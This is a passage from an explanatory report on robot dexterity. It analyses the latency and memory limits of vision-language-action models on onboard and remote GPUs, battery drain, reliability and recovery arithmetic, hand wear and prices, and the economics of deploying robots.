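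| Model | Size at 16 bits | Time to read once | Size at 4 bits | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 6 GB | 22 ms | 1.5 GB | 5.5 ms |
| 300 billion parameters | 600 GB | 2.2 s | 150 GB | 0.55 s |

The larger model doesn't fit in Thor's memory even at 4 bits per parameter, so the times for it are hypothetical. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters at each step, which cuts the reading time, but all of them still have to fit in memory.

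These times are for reading the model once, but many models have to be read several times. VLA-0, which has 3.75 billion parameters, writes out its movements as text, one piece at a time, and the computer has to read the whole model again for each piece. One reading takes at least 27 milliseconds and a chunk has 208 pieces, so the formula predicts at least 5.7 seconds per chunk, and Xu and colleagues measured 6.3 seconds.

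π0 works differently. It reads the large part of the model once and then refines the chunk in ten steps, using a part with only 300 million parameters. By Jiang and colleagues' calculation, that small part holds about a ninth of the parameters but takes half of the 53 milliseconds on Thor, because the chip reads it ten times.

A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its speed. Latency ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds across the models that Xu and colleagues tested on Thor, and differences in size explained only 9% of the variation. The number of steps mattered much more. Ten of the 19 configurations could produce the 20 actions a second that the test robot used.

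Software makes a large difference too. Xu and colleagues reduced the latency of π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model, from 318 to 44 milliseconds on the same computer. Compiling the program made it 2.5 times faster, using a specialized program to run it made it another 1.8 times faster, and rounding the parameters made it another 1.6 times faster. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in 318 milliseconds but only 2.2 centimetres in 44. The fastest version exists for only two of the 18 models, so most robot makers can't simply install it.

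Removing one delay makes the remaining ones matter more. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, preparing the images and text on the CPU grew from 12% to 39% of the total time as the other steps got faster. Waking idle CPU cores took up a third of that preparation time.

Thor can do 258 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about 945 in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Refining a chunk step by step takes only 20–150 operations per byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused while it waits for memory. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would barely speed up the refinement.

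Thor's memory is slow because it is a type designed to save power. Nvidia's B100, a data-centre GPU, reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, about 30 times as fast. Four of them could hold the 300-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and read it in about 19 milliseconds, ignoring the time the chips need to exchange results. Jiang and colleagues calculated the ideal speed of π0 and of three larger hypothetical versions:

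| Parameters | Chunks per second on Thor | Chunks per second on one B100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19.0 | 314 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 74 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 40 |
| 81.3 billion | doesn't fit | 9.6 |

Real software is slower than this. On a desktop GPU, a carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73–83% of the calculated speed.

### What it costs in battery

The Thor computer uses 40–130 watts, depending on its settings. The twenty small motors in the hypothetical hand together gave off 30 watts at full load, so Thor at its highest setting uses more than four times that.

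The main computer's power use is a minor problem for a large humanoid. If the battery holds 2,000 watt-hours and everything except the main computer uses 400 watts on average, the robot could run for 5 hours without the computer, 4.5 hours with Thor at 40 watts and 3.8 hours with Thor at 130 watts.

Running Thor onboard shortens a small robot's running time more than a large one's. At full power, Thor alone would empty the 216 watt-hour batteries of Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with one arm, in 1.7 hours. It would empty the 26 watt-hour battery of TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot without an arm, in 12 minutes. Pohland and colleagues report that computers like Thor drained batteries up to 160% faster, which leaves a robot with as little as 38% of its normal running time. A robot that normally uses about 80 watts would lose that much running time if its computer added 130 watts. Adamopoulos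 and colleagues cite the same study but give a smaller loss of running time, up to 45%.

Lowering the power limit also slows the model. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) found that Thor's predecessor, the Jetson Orin, slowed sharply when its limit dropped from 50 to 30 watts, especially with demanding models.

### Models small enough to carry

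Helix runs onboard Figure's robots. In 2025, Google DeepMind also released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs onboard robots without a network connection.

Other developers shrink existing models to fit on cheaper boards. π0.5 has 4.14 billion parameters, which take up about 8.3 gigabytes at 16 bits each, slightly too much for a board with 8 gigabytes of memory. In December 2026 the company Multiverse Computing released two versions of it, called Ash, that are 60% smaller. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that both run on an 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano Super, where the original ran out of memory. The company says they also beat the original on three public benchmarks. On one of these, Ash scored 30.8% compared with 20.5% for π0.5, which is still far too low for a reliable robot. Further training after the compression may explain the gain, since shrinking a model is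 unlikely to improve it by itself.

A model that fits in memory can still be slow. BitVLA allows each parameter only three values (−1, 0 and 1), which reduces its file from 5.6 to 1.34 gigabytes. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on an 8-gigabyte board, and it succeeded in all 200 attempts at simulated tasks. But it needed 356 milliseconds of computing per action, or nearly 3 seconds for each set of eight, so a robot that waited for it would be very slow.

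Rounding the parameters seems to do little harm to simple skills. Nguyen and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated attempts at 16 bits and in 190 at 4 bits, a difference that could be due to chance. When they also rounded the part that processes images, the model succeeded in 195. None of the tests involved fitting parts together to within a fraction of a millimetre, where small changes in movement would matter more.

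A useful robot also has to run programs other than a VLA. Pohland and colleagues couldn't fit their full set of programs for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects on an Orin with 32 gigabytes of memory. On boards with enough memory, mapping and planning took up to 383% longer than on a data-centre GPU.

### A server in the building or far away

Sending the work elsewhere can be faster than doing it on the robot, even with the network delay. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0, including the time to send the images and return the movements:

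| Computer | Connection | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thor | none, on the robot | 53 ms |
| B100 nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a fairly close data centre | cable | 23 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

These figures assume perfect software and a steady connection. Adamopoulos and colleagues measured real systems and found a smaller advantage. A nearby server with a powerful GPU, connected by Wi-Fi 7, answered up to about three times as fast as a Thor limited to 70 watts. Xu and colleagues got a larger speedup on Thor just by changing the software, although better software can speed up a server too.

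A nearby server can also serve many robots, because each robot needs a new chunk only a few times a second and the GPU can read the parameters once for several robots' requests. Adamopoulos and colleagues' system also runs the first part of the model for some robots at the same time as the second part for others, because the first mostly needs arithmetic and the second mostly needs memory. With four GPUs and eight different models, it served 64 robots and answered 98% of requests on time.

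A robot whose model runs over a network has to send images continuously, and Pohland and colleagues found that this video can overload the network. Compressing the images reduced the traffic but lowered success in handling objects by nearly 20%, perhaps because compression removes the fine detail that shows where a gripper touches an object.

Splitting a model between the robot and a server often fails to help. If a server runs the large part of π0 and the robot runs the small part, the server must send a large block of intermediate results for every chunk. Jiang and colleagues estimate that sending it takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G, so running the whole model on Thor is faster. The system that added current images to late results avoids much of this delay because the robot doesn't wait for the server.

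Many companies already use distant servers. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other companies adapt its models and run them over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows robots working in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, including a driverless wheel loader that fills dump trucks. Most were controlled from the cloud. The company says some had trouble with network connections, but doesn't identify them or give delays or success rates. Still, the examples show that companies can do some paid work this way.

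### Outages, privacy and price

A robot that depends on a server has very little time to cope with a lost connection. In the real-time chunking example, the robot requests a new chunk when it has half a second of movement left. If the answer takes longer, the robot runs out of instructions, possibly while holding a pan of hot soup. The grip and balance controllers therefore have to run on the robot, as does some way of putting things down safely. Levine suggested to Patel that a robot with a poor connection could switch to a "dumber reactive mode".

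Privacy is another reason to run the model at home, since a household robot's cameras record bedrooms, letters and visitors. A computer plugged into the wall would keep those images in the house without draining the robot's battery. Jiang and colleagues calculated that running the model over Wi-Fi on even a desktop gaming GPU, the RTX 4090, would be faster than running it on Thor in the robot. However, the owner has to pay for the computer, and this setup doesn't work for a robot that has to leave the house.

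Nvidia launched Thor's developer kit at $3,499 in August 2025, more than the roughly $3,000 that Physical Intelligence pays for an arm. Kits for 64 robots would cost about $224,000, so a shared four-GPU server saves money if it costs less than that to buy and run. The savings are largest when the robots work at different times, but all 64 stop if the server breaks down.

A remote server also gives a robot access to models that it can't run onboard. General language models such as GPT-6.2 Astra recently overtook specialized robot models on several tests, and developers offer the strongest of these general models only over the internet. A factory that uses its own server instead of a distant data centre can't run them either.

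Levine expects both arrangements to continue. Cheap robots would use remote computers, and more expensive ones would carry their own for places where the connection is unreliable, such as outdoors.

### Would a bigger computer make robots more dexterous?

Small on-board computers can't be the main reason robots lack dexterity, because robots still fail at tight insertion and many kinds of tool use in laboratories, where the computer doesn't have to fit on the robot. A pair of arms bolted to a table needs no battery, and a cable can connect it to the fastest GPU its owner can afford. On a B100, π0 could in theory produce a chunk every 3 milliseconds, far faster than a human reflex.

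The fastest parts of dexterity also need the least computing. A controller that tightens a grip when an object starts to slip can be a tiny program or a small neural network. It needs good sensors, responsive motors and the right training, which a larger chip would not provide.

Computing power could still matter indirectly. Larger models may handle contact better, but even a data-centre GPU can't run the largest ones fast enough for close control. The rapid improvement of general language models on robot tasks somewhat supports this idea. So far, though, those models have mostly succeeded at tasks that let the robot stop between movements, and nobody has shown that the same model would do much better at precise work if it answered a hundred times faster. Researchers could easily test this by pausing a simulation while the model computes each answer.

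Fast tasks are an exception. In Benjie Holson's egg-catching challenge, an egg thrown gently from three feet away arrives in about 0.46 seconds. A model that takes 318 milliseconds leaves the robot 0.14 seconds to move its hand and no chance to correct the movement. At 44 milliseconds, the robot has 0.41 seconds and time for several corrections. With good software, an existing robot computer can run the model fast enough for that.

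Memory and reasoning are harder to fit on a robot. Levine's robots folded laundry using only about one second of past images, but a household robot has to remember where it put the scissors an hour ago. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if π0 kept 1,000 earlier sets of images, computing each chunk of actions would take 768 milliseconds on Thor and 85 on a B100. At ten sets a second, 1,000 sets cover less than two minutes. Levine expects more compact ways of storing the past to help, since remembering a shopping list, for example, doesn't require keeping images.

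Planning suits a remote server much better than grip control does. A robot can wait two seconds to find out which cupboard to open, but it has to keep controlling its grip on the plates while it waits. For most household and factory tasks, then, the limits of on-board computing mainly affect how well a robot can remember and plan, how long its battery lasts and how much it costs.

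## How robots perform and wear at work

A laboratory robot can stop after twenty attempts to have its tendons tightened, but a robot at work has to repeat its job thousands of times, and for less than a person would cost. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated how close autonomous robots were to doing this on 14 tasks, excluding factory arms that follow a script and robots that people control remotely. Epoch AI doesn't sell robots, so the ratings are independent, but many of the figures behind them come from robot companies.

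| Rating | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| Production (proven commercial use) | Pick and place varied items | Navigate underwater |
| Pilot (real use, limited in area or scope) | none | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sort parcels on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
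| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals | |

Only one of the eleven handling tasks had reached production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a $300,000–500,000 machine unrelated to the small Stretch 3, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Warehouse work is arranged around both robots. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place.

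Homes vary, so a household robot needs skills that transfer to new rooms and objects. Rivière and Denain consider this transfer the main bottleneck, and they found good evidence of it for only two household tasks, laundry and tidying. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. By contrast, when the company demonstrated a robot using keys, the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

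*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That average depends heavily on which tasks it includes. For example, robots fold plain towels commercially, but none has cooked a pasta dish from start to finish.

### Demonstrations, pilots and paid work

Figures from outside the laboratory are scarce, and most come from companies. The table adds three sources to Epoch's evaluation: 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026); a Physical Intelligence post (2026) in which two partner companies describe their robots; and New Market Pitch's market summary, *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026).

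| Robot and job | Kind of use | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid, sorting parcels | one-hour demonstration | about 95% success | company, via Rivière and Denain |
| Apptronik's Apollo 2, picking car parts | pilot | 96% success | Google DeepMind, via 凤凰网科技 |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into battery packs | factory use | 99% success at human speed | company, via Rivière and Denain |
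| Ultra's robots, packing online orders | paid work | 96.4% autonomy over a full shift | Ultra, via Physical Intelligence |
| Dyna Robotics' robot, folding towels | paid work | 99% of 200,000 towels acceptable | company, via Rivière and Denain |
| Agility's Digit, carrying totes | paid work | over 100,000 totes moved | New Market Pitch |
| Warehouse robots such as Stretch | paid work | over 99% success, possibly 99.9% | interviews by Rivière and Denain |

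Dyna's percentage is the share of towels that passed a quality check, while Ultra's reflects how much of the work the robot did without human help. A robot could score well on Ultra's measure and still pack some orders badly.

Some of the totals are also smaller than they sound. A busy warehouse robot makes 8,000–10,000 grasps a day, according to Pei, so it would make 100,000 in 10 to 13 days. Carrying a tote also takes little dexterity. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, reportedly at 60% of human speed. That is about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would take about a minute, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison overstated the robot's relative speed.

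Remote staff step in when the model gets stuck, both at Ultra and at Weave, which folds laundry in a San Francisco laundromat. Physical Intelligence measures autonomy at Weave as a share of total time. If Ultra's figure is measured the same way, people controlled its robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At Weave, adding Weave's own recordings to the model's general training halved interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

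The newest pilot used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. In July the company's own figures had shown the previous generation to be slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*. DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 real tasks. Depending on the type of task, success rose by 30–100% relative to an earlier baseline, and the robots worked 20–30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some individual results:

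| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

A 100% relative gain only doubles the success rate, so tasks that went from 0% to 93% must be among the most favorable examples. But even the 40% success rate for folding trousers is progress on a soft object that the baseline couldn't fold at all.

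The pilot ran on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive said a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that it did only slightly worse on the real line. 凤凰网科技 notes that DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the robot could take over the job. If the 96% success rate is per bracket and a container holds ten, only about 66% of containers would be right without corrections (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

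### Recovery and remote help

The same arithmetic applies to any job with many steps. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job only about 61% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it could fail at only one step in about 5,000.

A robot that fixes its own mistakes can be much less precise. If each step succeeds with probability p and the robot recovers from a share r of its failures, the chance of completing n steps is

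[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With p still at 99% and 50 steps:

| After a failed step | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Nobody fixes it | 61% |
| The robot fixes half of its failures | 78% |
| The robot fixes 90% | 95% |
| The robot fixes 90%, and a remote person fixes 90% of the rest | 99.5% |

In the last case, the robot needs help in only about one job in 20. Teaching a robot to pick up a dropped sleeve may therefore be an easier way to make it reliable than teaching it never to drop one.

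The formula is somewhat optimistic. It treats every recovery as equally likely, but a robot that can't grip a slippery bag the first time will often fail the second time for the same reason. The robot also has to notice the failure, and it won't call for help if it seals a box without noticing that an item is missing. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as letting food burn while looking for a spatula.

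Remote help is affordable if one person can look after many robots. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, at random moments, two or more robots in a group of ten will need help at once about 5% of the time, and in a group of twenty about 16% of the time. Some will then have to wait, which a robot holding a parcel can do but one holding a pan of hot soup may not be able to.

How much a failure costs depends on where it happens. The human work that a robot saves is

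time saved per item = time a person needs − failure rate × time to fix a failure.

If a person needs 10 seconds to place a bracket and two minutes to correct a robot's mistake, a 4% failure rate uses up, on average, 4.8 of the 10 seconds saved per bracket. A 0.1% rate uses up only 0.12 seconds. If each mistake also makes 20 people on a production line wait for those two minutes, it wastes 40 minutes of work, and even a 0.5% failure rate wastes more time than the robot saves. A factory can avoid these delays by having the robot fill containers well ahead of time, so that someone can check them before they reach the line.

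### How many grasps a hand survives

Every retry is another grasp, which adds wear. Pei reports that makers rate leading hands for 300,000–500,000 cycles. At 8,000–10,000 grasps a day, a hand would reach its rating after

300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30 days at the earliest, or 500,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 62 days at the latest.

This roughly matches the weeks to three months of continuous factory work that Chinese industry insiders gave for advanced hands with touch sensors.

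A rating isn't a lifetime, however, because wear depends steeply on load. For a ball bearing, life is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ load³,

and gear teeth are often more sensitive still. If bearings were the first part to fail and a warehouse loaded them twice as heavily as the maker's test did, the rated 300,000 cycles would shrink to 37,500, less than four days of work at the faster pace. At half the test load, the hand would last eight times as long, or 240 days.

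Makers can also count cycles differently. Opening and closing an empty hand strains it much less than grasping a box, and a single job such as turning a screw may bend each finger dozens of times. One maker may consider a hand to have failed when it stops moving, and another when a slack tendon makes it inaccurate. Hands with more motors also have more parts that can break. If each of a hand's 20 motors has a 99% chance of lasting for the rated number of cycles, and failures are independent, all 20 will last that long in about 82% of hands.

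The reports from actual use are worrying but limited. Integrators, the firms that install robots for customers, said some popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Pei doesn't name the hands, and 5 kilograms may have been more than their makers recommend. Figure reported that the forearm was the most common point of failure in its pilot at BMW. Forearms contain wrist joints and wiring, and in many designs the finger motors too. The result shows that the parts needed to move a hand can limit a robot that otherwise works, but not that the fingers themselves were weak.

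Easier repairs would help. The open-source ORCA hand has joints that dislocate before they break, and it ran without a failure for 10,000 cycles, about as many as in one day of warehouse work. Pei thinks industrial use will require hands that last a million cycles, tests at stated loads, and parts that workers can swap quickly. Even a million-cycle hand would reach its rating in 100–125 days at the warehouse pace. In a home, where a robot might make 1,000 grasps a day, a hand rated for 300,000 would reach its rating in 300 days.

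### What hands cost and who makes the motors

The prices Pei collected differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Hand | Independently driven joints | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | about $930 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | about $6,500 |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | about $16,000 |
| Allegro Hand V5 | 16 | about $17,000 |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | over $100,000 |

The parts for a simple open-source hand cost a laboratory a few hundred dollars, not counting the work of assembling and supporting it.

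For heavy use, the price per grasp matters more than the purchase price. The Wuji Hand's maker says it lasts more than 300,000 cycles. If a buyer replaced the whole hand at 300,000, each grasp would cost about 5.3 cents. In a busy warehouse, that comes to $430–530 a day, enough to pay a person $20 an hour for 21 to 27 hours. Replacing one worn finger would presumably cost much less than a new hand, but a warehouse that only needs to move parcels would still be better off with a suction cup.

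The 16–20 tiny motors in a hand with many joints make up most of its cost. A few European suppliers lead the market for these motors. Chinese alternatives reportedly sell for 30–40% of the import price, but they still trail at the smallest sizes, where motors are already weak for their weight.

Demand for these motors could grow quickly. Market trackers estimate, in unaudited figures, that China sold about 19,000 robot hands in 2025, and they forecast 70,000 for 2026 and 430,000 for 2030. If each hand sold in 2030 had 20 motors, that would take 8.6 million motors. The true number would be lower because many factory hands have only six. More production should lower prices, but a shortage of good small motors could delay the hands that need them most.

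### Is speed the main obstacle?

Rivière and Denain argue that long hours can offset a robot's slowness, because it can work 20 hours a day. That equals two and a half eight-hour shifts, so a robot 2.5 times slower than a person gets as much done in a day as one worker. A robot three times slower does 83% as much, and one ten times slower does 25%.

The 20 hours depend on the battery. Wheeled robots can run for 10–20 hours, but the best four-legged ones run for only about two. The humanoid in the earlier battery example, with a full-size computer on board, runs for about four hours, so it can't finish a normal shift on one charge. If it then charges for two hours, it works 16 hours a day and can be at most twice as slow as a person to keep up. Swapping batteries removes most of the charging time. UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid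 Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

Speed also affects cost. Let s be how many times slower than a person the robot is. Then the cost of replacing one hour of human work is

s × (robot's cost per hour + share of time it needs help × helper's hourly wage).

Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years, and needs help 3.6% of the time from someone earning $20 an hour. The prices below for Figure's humanoid and Unitree's G1 come from Rivière and Denain.

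| Robot's price | 2 times slower | 4 times slower | 10 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 (Figure) | $16 | $32 | $79 |
| $13,500 (Unitree G1) | $3 | $6 | $15 |

The expensive robot has to work at nearly half human speed to beat a $20 wage. The cheap one could be ten times slower and still save money, if it could do the job and lasted 18,000 hours. These calculations leave out electricity, installation, repairs and replacement hands, so the real costs would be higher.

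Slowness also makes human help more expensive. A robot that is ten times slower than a person and needs help 10% of the time takes up an hour of a helper's time for every hour of work it replaces, so it saves nothing even if the robot is free. The start-up Loki Robotics ran eight-hour cleaning shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, with a robot that took out the trash roughly ten times slower than a person. The company says many unusual cases needed a remote operator.

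Most handling robots that already earn money are fast. Vulcan works at close to human speed and Stretch apparently exceeds it, while Dyna's robot folds napkins at 60% of human speed. This might mean that customers demand speed, or only that tasks robots can do reliably are also quick to do. Epoch's view is most convincing for homes, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. It is less convincing for factories, where robots must keep pace with the production line, and slow ones can do so only in greater numbers, which takes more floor space.

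### Hand, policy or economics

For order packing and varied laundry, companies are reducing the policy's limitations faster than any others. Ultra's success rate rose when it moved from one Physical Intelligence model to the next, and Weave needed less help after more training. Neither company attributes these gains to a new hand. The policy also causes much of the difficulty in unfamiliar kitchens, where the robot may face a problem it has never practised, such as a nearly full dishwasher or dried food.

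The robot's body limits other jobs more strictly. Loki's robot has only one arm, so it can't tie a trash bag however good its model is. Wear matters most in warehouses and factories, where thousands of grasps a day can wear out an expensive hand in a couple of months. A better policy can slow this wear by making the robot grip more gently and miss less often, but the gears will still wear out eventually.

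A robot can be capable enough for factory work and still not sell. Factories have long divided their work between specialized machines and people, and Rivière and Denain describe one view that this has left relatively few jobs where dexterity is the bottleneck. A machine built for one task will usually beat a general-purpose robot that has learned only that task. The opposing view is that cheaper, more adaptable robots would let small firms automate even if they can't afford a custom assembly line. Both views could be true, because a large car plant and a small workshop have different alternatives to a humanoid.

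Rivière and Denain think a household robot could find a large market at around $20,000 if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. An American who pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover that price in a little over two years if the robot did all of the cleaner's work and needed no costly repairs. 1X already offers its Neo humanoid for $20,000, but the reliability is further off. Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in only 56% of its attempts at three chores in unfamiliar homes.
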